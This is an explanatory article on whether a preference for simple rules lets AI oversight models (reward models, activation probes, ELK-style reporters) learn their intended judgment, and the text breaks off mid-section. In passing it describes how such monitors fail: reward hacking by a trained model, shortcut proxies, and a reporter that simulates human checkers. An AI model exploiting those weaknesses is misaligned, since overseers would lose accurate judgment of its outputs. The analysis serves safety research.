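# Whether a Preference for Simple Rules Makes AI Oversight Models Generalize Correctly

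## Oversight models and the rules their training data leave open

An oversight model is a machine-learning model whose output people use to judge, score or monitor another AI system. Companies that build large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write text of their own, need oversight models because their systems produce far more than any staff could read, and some of it is too difficult for most readers to check. An oversight model learns a rule for judging from examples, but many different rules fit any finite set of examples. The usual training methods tend to choose simpler rules among those that fit, a tendency called a simplicity preference. This preference may lead a model to the rule its designers intended, or to a cruder rule that gives the same verdicts on the examples.

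### Reward models, probes and reporters

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, a score for the response. Its training data are comparisons, which *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) sets out as triples: a prompt, a response that raters preferred, and one that they liked less. Developers usually start from a language model, which can already process the text, and adjust it until the preferred responses score higher. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

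P(raters prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A gap of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88 percent, and a gap of 0 corresponds to 50 percent. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score on its own is not the chance that an answer is correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Training compares pairs, but developers use the trained model to score responses one at a time, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) explains. They often use these scores to train another language model to produce responses that score well.

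A probe is a small classifier that takes another model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text, and outputs a score for some property such as harmful intent. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran labeled prompts through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, saved the activations from a middle layer, and fitted a logistic regression or a small neural network to the labels. A score above a threshold on a new prompt can trigger an intervention. Google DeepMind now runs such probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They add little computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations.

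*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe from Reflection AI that gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). With the threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages in a test set. A language model that read the text caught 72.7 percent. Another language model produced the probe's training labels, more than a million of them, by applying a written policy.

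Reporters come from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the forecast picture would still look fine. The predictor's internal state should nonetheless reflect the tampering, because otherwise its forecasts would be wrong. A reporter is a model that takes this internal state and a question, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and outputs an answer. It is trained on questions about simple scenes that people have answered confidently.

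The nearest working counterpart is the activation oracle, a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The oracle is usually a further-trained copy of the model under study (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026). In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers, including whether a movie review was positive, what tone a hidden instruction had asked for, and which words came next. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracles named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. They often guessed wrong, and they tended to answer even when their confidence was low.

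### Training on cases that people can check

Labels have to come from cases where a person, or a model standing in for one, can tell the right answer, and these are also the cases where oversight models are least needed. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) describe the hope that developers can train a reward model on examples they are sure about, such as responses to a request for a healthy grocery list, and then rely on it to judge responses to a request for major advances in AI safety research. Christiano and colleagues explain that training directly on the hard questions would mean using unreliable labels, because human evaluators would often answer those questions incorrectly.

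The labeling procedure that Alfano and colleagues used leaves the same gap. Their judge model works through a branching series of policy questions about each passage and may explore both branches where it is uncertain. A passage gets a label only if every outcome it could reach is the same. Unlabeled passages stay in the training data as context but don't directly affect what the probe learns to classify as harmful. In use, however, the probe scores borderline passages like any others.

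A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model trained on and the cases people use it on. Much of learning theory excludes such shifts by assuming that training and test cases are independent draws from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). This assumption routinely fails for oversight models. Kramár and colleagues built all their test sets to differ from the training data, and found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. They estimate that training on long prompts would have raised costs more than tenfold, so they designed probes that work better on long prompts. People can at least check long prompts, so a developer with more money could label more of them, but money does not help in the same way when no one can supply the label.

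Using a reward model to train a language model creates its own distribution shift. Raters compare responses from one language model, and developers then use the resulting scores to change how a language model responds, so the reward model can end up scoring responses unlike those the raters compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well but fail at the real objective, as an example of this shift. Training for high scores leads the model to responses that the comparisons did little to constrain. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes a separate error term for the mismatch, and one way to reduce it is to collect comparisons of responses closer to what the changed model writes.

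*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists three conditions for a judgment learned on easy cases to hold on hard ones. Good performance on the training task must indicate good performance on the real task, and both that link and the performance itself must survive the shift from easy cases to hard ones. Nobody can measure this directly when the answers can't be checked, so Clymer and colleagues use stand-ins, which are shifts from easy to hard tasks where the answers are known. In one of them, a reward model trained on easy visual-pattern puzzles reached 75 percent accuracy on much harder ones, where guessing gives 50 percent. This result is encouraging, but it comes from puzzles with known solutions, and extending it to problems with unknown solutions relies on analogy.

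### A toy example: the correct answer is always the longer one

Suppose developers train a reward model on 1,000 examples. Each example has a question asking for a country's capital, a correct answer, a wrong answer, and a label marking which is correct. Every answer starts with the name of a city, followed by an explanation. Because of how the data happened to be collected, the correct answer is also the longer one in all 1,000 examples.

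If the correct answer is also the longer one in all 1,000 of an oversight model's training comparisons, the rules "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the longer answer" both match every label. So does "prefer the longer answer unless the question is about Peru, and then prefer the correct one". Training measures only how well a rule matches the labels, so it can't distinguish between these three. They differ when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one. The first rule picks the correct answer, the second picks the wrong one, and the third picks the correct one only if the question is about Peru.

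Setting aside 200 of the examples as a test would not show which rule the model had learned, because the correct answer is the longer one there too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, and compared them on tests designed to resemble practical use. Models that had done equally well on held-out data behaved differently on these tests, in applications from medical imaging to language processing. For reward models, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise warns that high accuracy on familiar preference data does not guarantee good results later.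 Probes have the same weakness. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, observe that a probe may fail on a new dataset even though the monitored model does represent the property, because the probe has learned a correlation specific to its own training set.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this failure from a more familiar one, in which a wrong rule fits the training data better than the correct rule. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the ink reflected the doctors' judgment, a model that ignored it would have scored worse on the training data. In the toy example, training can select a wrong rule even though the correct rule scores at least as well.

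When several rules fit the training data equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980, quoted in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995), as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins distinguish limits on which rules a learner can express from the order in which it searches through them. A reward model that received only the first word of each answer could not express the length rule. One that receives whole answers can express both rules, so its order of preference matters. A preference for simple rules is a bias of this second kind.

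The intended rule is the one the designers want the model to apply in every case, including cases they cannot check. Here it is "prefer the correct answer". A proxy is a different rule that agrees with the intended rule on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. A proxy is a shortcut if the model learns it because it is easier to represent or learn than the intended rule. "Prefer the longer answer" is certainly a proxy and very likely a shortcut. Clymer and colleagues note that real reward models also tend to favor longer answers.

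Developers could distinguish the length rule from the intended one by adding pairs in which the correct answer is short. This wouldn't work for the proxy "prefer the answer that a human checker would accept" when human checkers supply every label, because every label they could add would agree with the proxy. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, a reporter that follows this proxy is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would answer, rather than a direct translator, which outputs what the predictor has inferred about the world.

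### Measures of simplicity

Whether a learner prefers simpler rules depends on how simplicity is measured, and there is no agreed measure. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists half a dozen definitions from recent work on neural networks, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary a rule draws between classes and the number of parameters a model needs to learn the rule. Five broad measures cover most of the arguments about oversight models.

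| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Bits needed to specify a rule in a given language or code | A 50-character line of code, at 8 bits a character, takes 400 bits |
| Capacity of a class of rules | The most cases that the class can label in every possible way (its VC dimension) | One case for rules of the form "accept if longer than t words"; three for straight lines that divide points in a plane |
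| Size of weights | The sum of the squares of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Weights of 3 and 4 give 25; weights of 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.25 |
| Computation time | Steps needed to apply the rule to one case | Counting the words in a 200-word answer takes about 200 steps |
| Number of examples needed to learn | Labeled cases required before a learner reaches a set accuracy | A rule that takes 50 cases is simpler than one that takes 5,000 |

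Description length has the most theory behind it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use a version in which at most 2^k rules can have a length of k bits or less, so short descriptions are scarce and a learner cannot call everything simple. The minimum description length principle (MDL) builds a method of learning on this measure. In the form that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives, a learner chooses the model M that minimizes

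L(M) + L(D | M)

which is the bits for the model plus the bits for the data D given the model. In the toy example both rules predict all 1,000 labels without error, so the labels cost nothing extra under either, and the choice falls entirely on L(M).

Weight size is of more practical interest because developers can penalize it directly with a regularizer, a term added to the training loss to discourage some property of the model. Mahadik and Skapars trained their probes with a penalty on weight size, which is the default in the software they used. Capacity, unlike the other measures, is a property of a whole class of rules rather than a single rule.

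The measures overlap. Gordon and desJardins mention work from the 1980s that uses the VC dimension to bound how many examples a learner needs. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) treat the size of a probe and the amount of data it needs as two ways of expressing the same effort. Paren expects most of the definitions to agree in practice because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function.

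Description length and computation time can rank rules differently, as the quiz about capitals shows. The rule "prefer the longer answer" fits in a line of code, about 400 bits. The rule "prefer the correct answer" needs a table of some 195 countries and their capitals, which takes about 31,000 bits at 20 characters an entry. The length rule is therefore far simpler by description length. But if the answers run to about 200 words each, the length rule has to count about 400 words for every pair. The correctness rule looks up one entry in its table and compares it with the two cities that open the answers, which takes only a handful of steps, so it is simpler by computation time.

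The example is contrived, and Paren's expectation may well hold for most rules that networks learn in practice. But a designer who wants to reward simplicity has to choose a measure of it, and in this example that choice determines which rule is favored.

### Two questions about simple rules

Whether a preference for simple rules helps an oversight model depends on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether simple rules are more often true, so that a learner that favors them will predict better across the problems it is likely to meet. Philosophers of science and learning theorists have mostly debated this question. The second is whether the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the training data, which has to be checked for each task.

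Even if a preference for simple rules makes models generalize correctly in general, it does not follow that it will do so for oversight models, because of where their labels come from. A physicist who fits a simple law to measurements hopes to recover the process that produced them. A person, or another model, produces an oversight model's labels by trying to apply the intended rule to whatever examples the developers collected. A learner could recover that process perfectly and still not have the intended rule. Christiano and colleagues concede that, for reporters, predicting what people would say is in a sense the correct way to reproduce the labels, since people wrote them.

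Even if simple rules were true nine times in ten, that would not help the developers with their 1,000 examples. The rule with the shortest description that fits those examples is "prefer the longer answer", so the more the developers trusted short descriptions, the more firmly they would settle on that rule.

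## How training comes to prefer simple rules

Even if the developers with 1,000 questions about capitals never asked for a short rule, their reward model would probably tend toward one. Part of a trained network's preference for simple rules comes from settings that developers choose, such as penalties on large weights. The rest comes from the network itself and remains even without any penalties.

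### Preferences that designers add

The most familiar added preference is weight decay, a regularizer that charges the model for the size of its weights. Training then minimizes

loss on the labels + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ is a number the developers choose. A weight stays large only if it improves the fit enough to cover its cost. In an experiment that *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* reports, researchers inserted false connections into a network built from known biological interactions. Training tended to prune the false connections, and stronger weight decay increased the pruning.

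Developers can also favor simple rules by stopping training early. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, summarize a finding by Kalimeris and colleagues that a network's early progress is mostly what a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a single flat boundary, could achieve. The network learns more complex functions later, so stopping early tends to leave it with a simpler one.

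A small model does not necessarily learn a simple rule, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to the complexity of what a network computes. *Inductive biases stick around*, an essay on AI alignment, notes that among models that fit their training data perfectly, larger ones often generalize better. It argues that if training favors simple functions, the larger model may have found the simpler one. Relying on small models for oversight is also worrying because they may learn shortcuts. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes using a low-capacity network to detect shortcuts: if it does well on a problem that has resisted solution for decades, the data probably contain one.

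A code-length penalty is the most direct of these methods. It adds the number of bits needed to write the model down to the loss. This number is the L(M) term in the minimum description length principle. No general procedure can find the shortest description of a model, so developers have to penalize its length in a particular code.

### Random weights mostly give simple functions

Researchers measure which functions a network tends to compute before training by giving it random weights many times and recording the function it computes each time. The mapping from weights to functions is called the parameter-function map. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates P(f), the probability of getting f from random weights.

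A network with a single input shows why randomly chosen weights produce some functions more often than others. Let the input x be 0 or 1, let the output be 1 if wx + c is above zero and 0 otherwise, and draw w and c independently from the same bell curve centered on zero. Only four functions are possible: always 1, always 0, copy the input, and reverse the input. When x is 0, the output depends only on c. Changing x to 1 flips the output only if w has the opposite sign to c and is larger in size, which happens in a quarter of draws. The two constant functions therefore each get 3/8 of the draws, and the other two each get 1/8. If all four functions were equally likely, each would get 1/4.

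For larger networks the same pattern takes the form of an upper bound. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, take it from earlier work by two of them:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

The symbol ≲ means "at most about". K(f) is the description length of f in bits, which researchers estimate with a compression program because they cannot compute it exactly. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The constant a sets how quickly the bound falls with each extra bit, and b shifts the whole bound up or down. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function that takes 10 bits to describe can turn up in at most about one draw in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits in at most about one in a billion. Complex functions must therefore be rare, but some simple functions may be rare too.

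Each complex function is unlikely, but there are far more complex functions than simple ones, because the number of functions with a K-bit description grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose each function's probability is close to the ceiling. If a is 1, the two trends cancel, and all the 30-bit functions together are about as likely as all the 10-bit ones. If a is 0.8, the total probability at each level of complexity grows as 2^(0.2K), so the 100-bit functions together are about a thousand times as likely as the 50-bit ones. A modestly weaker preference for simplicity is therefore enough to make most of the draws complex functions.

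### Experiments with Boolean functions

Mingard and colleagues tested this account on functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. The inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible lists. They estimated a function's complexity from how well its list compresses. Their main network had 10 layers of 40 units, large enough to express any of these functions, and they drew its weights at random 100 million times.

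Earlier studies had struggled to change the strength of the preference, which made it hard to show that the preference was responsible for good generalization. Mingard and colleagues changed it using the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. With an S-shaped curve called tanh, drawing the weights from a wider distribution makes the network's functions more complex. At a standard deviation of 1, the draws spread almost evenly across levels of complexity, as expected if a is close to 1. At a standard deviation of 8, most draws were complex functions. The simplest functions were still some 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by even more.

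They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker preference made significantly more errors than those with the stronger one. On very complex targets, both did badly. Across 1,000 starting points per target, the networks with the stronger preference most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with the weaker one tended to learn more complex functions.

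The same researchers also added a preference for simplicity by discarding every function above a complexity cap. When they set the cap below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. Error was lowest when the cap equaled the target's complexity. As they raised the cap further, error grew steadily for the learner that picked at random but hardly changed for the network with the strong inbuilt preference. In this setting, at least, the cap did little for a network that already favored simple functions.

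Similar trends appeared in image recognition. Widening the distribution of starting weights or adding layers to tanh networks raised the error, both with 1,000 training images of handwritten digits and with 5,000 small photographs of objects and animals. The advantage of the simpler networks shrank when the researchers made the target more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the digit labels.

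These experiments explain how a network that can represent an enormous number of wrong rules can still find a good one. But they satisfy the i.i.d. assumption, and the same target supplies both the training and test answers. The reward model for capitals has a different problem, because the length rule would pass this kind of test. The tendency to learn a rule simpler than the target is also a concern, because shortcuts are often simpler than the target.

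### Architecture or gradient descent

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. For years, the leading explanation of the simplicity preference was that gradient descent steers networks toward simple solutions. Kalimeris and colleagues' work on early training supports this explanation, as does an experiment by Shah and colleagues that Lai and Jin describe. The inputs in that experiment had one feature that separated the classes with a single boundary and another that needed several. Networks trained by gradient descent relied on the single-boundary feature, even when it left a narrower gap between the classes.

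Other results suggest that gradient descent is not the whole explanation. Much of the argument had centered on its usual "stochastic" form, which estimates each step from a small random batch of data. Geiping and colleagues, whose work Lai and Jin also review, instead used the full dataset at every step and added explicit regularization. They reached 95.67 percent accuracy on a standard image test, matching a well-tuned stochastic baseline. Chiang and colleagues used no gradients and reached comparable test accuracy.

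In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined untrained networks. They drew random weights, computed each network's output on a grid of points, and measured how rapidly the output varied and how well it compressed. Virtually every network with the ReLU activation function, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone, computed a simple function, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh or sine as the activation function, larger weights and extra layers made the functions much more complex. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a common range, and residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged, tended to make the functions simpler. Multiplying internal values together, as language models do in their attention layers, tended to make them more complex. Widening the layers made no difference,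 which is another reason to doubt that a small model means a simple rule.

Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions. Gradient descent could train this network, but the network was practically useless. Starting gradient descent from a complex function did not help an ordinary architecture reach a complex solution. They also sampled text from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The text was relatively repetitive, and swapping the activation function changed how repetitive it was, much as swapping it had affected the small networks.

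This evidence suggests that the preference comes mainly from the architecture, at least for small networks. Mingard and colleagues could use random draws of weights and the training data to largely predict the complexity of the functions that trained Boolean networks learned. They accept that gradient descent can add preferences of its own, and suspect that these matter a good deal in large language models. No one has separated the effects of architecture and gradient descent with comparable precision at that scale. For developers, this means that changing the training algorithm probably won't remove the preference. Weight decay may also have less effect than its description suggests, since random ReLU networks compute simple functions whether their weights are large or small.

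### Where a weaker preference does better

If architecture sets the strength of the preference, developers can adjust it, but the best setting varies. In one of the 2024 experiments, Teney and colleagues trained networks to predict a number from images that each showed a handwritten digit beside a colored strip. Both the digit and the color corresponded to the number, so a network could fit the training data by learning either. Networks with a strong simplicity preference learned the color. Those with an intermediate preference did best on the digit, and those with a weaker preference did worse on it.

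A follow-up, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the best setting automatically. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop reshaped the activation function to improve accuracy on validation data. For classifying images, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a slightly smoothed version that closely resembles one already in wide use. On other kinds of task it found irregular curves that let networks learn more complex functions, and these did better:

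| Task | Result with ReLU | Result with a learned activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting an image's class as a number | Much less accurate than ordinary classification | Clearly more accurate, with more complex functions |
| 16 datasets in table form | Generally worse than decision trees | Gap with decision trees eliminated |
| Remainder arithmetic, such as (x + y) mod 27 | Long delay before the network generalizes | About 10 times faster |
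| 22 arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, one shared activation function | 19.9 percent average accuracy | 61.5 percent average accuracy |

Accuracy peaked at low complexity on some tabular datasets, where ReLU was already adequate, and at high complexity on others. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, and a network that favors smooth functions has difficulty learning such jumps.

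The experiment closest to oversight used collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, both of which predicted the training label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, and their accuracy was 10 percent, no better than chance, when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function shifted them toward the photograph. Longer training then pulled them back toward the digit, so in this case stopping early preserved some use of the more complex feature. However, Teney and colleagues needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label to find that activation function. Developers of an oversight model cannot collect equivalent examples for cases in which no one knows the right verdict.

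In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) tested larger models, versions of OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with text. They strengthened or weakened the preference for simple rules by smoothing the activation function or rescaling the layer normalization, and measured it by how much more the output responded to broad patterns in an image than to fine detail. On a fresh set of test photographs, a model called ResNet-50 did best when they strengthened its preference considerably, and its accuracy rose from 90.2 to 92.3 percent. On photographs from wildlife cameras, which contain more intricate detail, a smaller increase worked best. A model with a different architecture and a stronger initial preference did best on the wildlife photographs when they weakened that preference.

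The same change that helped ResNet-50 on the fresh photographs reduced its accuracy from 41 to 27 percent under a standard attack that alters pixels slightly to cause mistakes. This trade-off is a concern for reward models because training a language model to raise their scores exposes them to both unfamiliar responses and something like an attack. The image results give little reason to expect that one strength of preference for simple rules would work well for both, though they don't establish that a reward model would face the same trade-off.

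Pretrained forecasting models show a similar split. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, found that reading a series in longer chunks makes a model favor slow trends. This preference works well on standard benchmarks but poorly on chaotic systems, where rapid changes carry essential information.

### What pretraining makes cheap

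The experiments with random weights concern networks with no prior training. A reward model usually starts from a trained language model, so we need to know which rules it can learn through small changes to that model.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure the step. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as

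C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

where δ is a chosen level of performance, such as 90 percent of math problems correct. The program may contain a prompt, a few new weights, or compressed examples for further training, and everything in it counts toward its length except standard software libraries. No one can compute the true minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit. They tested three open models on math problems, translation and following instructions. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks.

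They also compared versions of the models from different stages of training. Strong performance first became possible after pretraining, but getting the best performance from a pretrained model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, much shorter programs reached the same performance. The same task can therefore require a long program with one version of a model and a short one with the next.

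Pretraining changes how the two rules in the quiz about capitals compare. The rule "prefer the correct answer" took about 31,000 bits because it needed a table of capitals, but a language model already contains that table. A reward model built on that model needs only enough extra information to find the stored answer and compare it with the responses. "Prefer the longer answer" was short to begin with, and the extra information it needs now depends on how readily the model represents length. Pretraining might narrow the gap between the two rules or even reverse it. The measurements by Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not show which, because they concern how well a short program performs a task, not which rule a model learns when several fit the labels.

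*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about reward models. The study examined 10 leading reward models, each built on a language model from either Meta's Llama family or Google's Gemma family. Each reward model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data, yet the Llama version gave its top scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to forms of "Love". The underlying language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these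 words, before any preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, changing only the starting model. The gap between these models was widest at the start, narrowed early, and leveled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Bringing Llama and Gemma close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. Although these experiments did not measure simplicity itself, they show that when comparisons leave a judgment open, the starting model helps determine it, so two teams with the same data and the same penalties can end up with different rules.

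Penalties may preserve differences between starting models. Another group trained reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a regularizer that keeps the starting model's ability to generate text, and a striking gap remained between the models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. Christian and colleagues suspect that the regularizer contributed, though they have not isolated its effect. If they are right, this kind of penalty favors rules close to what the starting model already does, so the choice of starting model also determines which rules count as simple.

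## Arguments that simpler hypotheses predict better

Training gives networks a preference for simple rules whether or not developers intend it. Developers have reason to welcome this preference if simpler hypotheses predict better, which many textbooks claim under the name Occam's razor. The five main arguments for this claim start from different premises, and most do not imply that a simple hypothesis is more likely to be true.

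### The Bayesian argument

Someone flips a coin 10 times and gets 5 heads. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. Another is that it lands heads with some unknown probability p, where every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The second hypothesis is more flexible. It includes the fair coin as the case p = 1/2, so some version of it always fits the result at least as well. A Bayesian compares the two by how probable each made the result before the first flip:

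P(5 heads | fair coin) = 252 / 1,024 ≈ 0.246

P(5 heads | unknown bias) = 1 / 11 ≈ 0.091

Of the 1,024 possible sequences of 10 flips, 252 contain 5 heads, so a fair coin gives 5 heads with probability 252/1,024, or about 0.25. Under the other hypothesis, averaging over all values of p makes each count of heads from 0 to 10 equally likely, so the probability of 5 heads is 1/11, or about 0.09. The result therefore favors the fair coin by about 2.7 to 1. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the probability that the coin is fair is now about 73 percent.

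The flexible hypothesis does worse because its probabilities have to add up to 1, and most of that total is spread over results that did not happen. Statisticians call this penalty the Occam factor. It can outweigh a better fit. If the coin lands heads 7 times in 10 flips, a bias of 0.7 makes that result 2.3 times as probable as a fair coin does, yet the evidence still favors the fair coin over the unknown bias by about 1.3 to 1. With 9 heads, the evidence favors the unknown bias by about 9 to 1.

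The size of the penalty depends on how widely the flexible hypothesis spreads its probability. If p could only lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the fair coin's advantage after 5 heads in 10 flips would shrink to about 1.07 to 1. The comparison also favors exact fairness by putting half the starting probability on p = 0.5 and spreading the other half over all other values. That is reasonable for coins, but it relies on knowing that most coins are close to fair.

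The Occam factor is of little use for choosing between rules that all fit the training labels perfectly. An earlier version of the study of Boolean functions, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, gives the form that Bayes' rule takes in this case:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) for every function f that fits the training set S, and 0 for every other function

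Here P(f) is the probability of getting f from random weights, and P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit the labels. Each of these functions gives the labels probability 1, so the labels are not evidence for one over another. In the quiz about capitals, whichever of the length rule and the correctness rule was more probable before training is still more probable afterward, by the same ratio.

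Mingard and colleagues use P(S), the probability that random weights fit the training labels, to bound a learner's error on new cases. The error is at most about ln(1/P(S))/m, where m is the number of training examples. If random weights fit 64 training labels once in a million draws, the bound is about 22 percent. A learner with no preference among functions would fit them once in 2^64 draws, which gives a bound of 69 percent, worse than guessing. A preference for simple functions therefore lowers the bound when simple functions fit the labels, but raises it when only complex ones do.

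### Few rules are short

Another argument uses counting instead of prior probabilities. There are few short rules, so if one fits a lot of data, it is unlikely to do so by luck.

Suppose a rule gets more than a fraction ε of cases wrong. The chance that it nevertheless matches m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). With an error of 7 percent and 10,000 examples, this is about 10^−304. At most 2^L rules have descriptions of L bits or less, and for L = 1,000 that is about 10^301 rules. Multiplying the two shows that the chance of any bad rule among them fitting all the examples is about one in a thousand. Setting the product equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for the error gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule of at most L bits that fits all m examples satisfies

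error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With δ = 0.05, the bound works out as follows:

| Description length | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 bits | 70% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 bits | No limit | 69% | 7% |

The risk δ applies to the procedure, not to any particular rule. If δ is 5 percent, at most 5 percent of training sets would be misleading enough to break the bound, but the rule a developer ends up with does not necessarily have a 95 percent chance of being good.

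Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a version that allows for mistakes on the training data:

error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

For a 1,000-bit rule and 10,000 examples, the second term is about 19 percentage points, so allowing for mistakes makes the guarantee much weaker. This version covers rules of every length at once, with weaker guarantees for longer ones. It can give a useful result even for a network with more parameters than training examples, if the trained network compresses well.

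In 1987, the computer scientist Anselm Blumer and colleagues gave an influential version of the counting argument, concluding that Occam's razor leads to hypotheses that will probably predict future observations. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann showed in 2020 that the same reasoning supports the opposite advice. His "Anti-Occam algorithm" chooses from a small set of rules that all have long descriptions. If a developer picks out 2^1,000 rules before looking at any data, each taking at least 10,000 bits to describe, and one of them fits all 10,000 examples, the bound on its error is 7 percent, the same as for a rule of 1,000 bits. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) reviews the exchange.

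In 1978, the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived several results that linked simplicity to credibility, but warned that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis". The results depended on the number of hypotheses the learner considered, so any equally small set would have done as well, whether or not its rules were simple. Another difficulty is that a rule's length depends on the language it is written in.

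Herrmann's objection succeeds against the claim that shortness itself makes a rule reliable. But the counting argument gives a good reason to commit to a limited set of rules before seeing the data. Limiting description length is a convenient way to do so because there are few short rules, whereas a set of long rules is small only if someone has selected it. However, the bound does not ensure that any rule in the set will fit the data. Pedro Domingos, another computer scientist, stressed in 1999 that the guarantee applies only if, "by good fortune", one of the chosen rules agrees closely with the data.

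Domingos also separated two claims that people often make under the same name. He accepted that simplicity is desirable for its own sake, for instance because people can understand and check a simple rule more easily. He rejected the second claim, that of two rules with the same training error, the simpler will probably make fewer errors on new cases. Developers of oversight models could want a simple probe because it is easier to understand and check, even if the second claim were false.

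### Akaike's criterion

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a different reason to penalize flexibility, which depends on noise in the data. Fitting a curve to noisy measurements adjusts it partly to the real pattern and partly to accidents of the sample. This makes the fit look better than it should, and it makes predictions of new data worse. For large samples, Akaike showed that the two effects together average about one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter that the fit adjusts. An estimate of how well a family of curves will predict is therefore

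ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting member) − k

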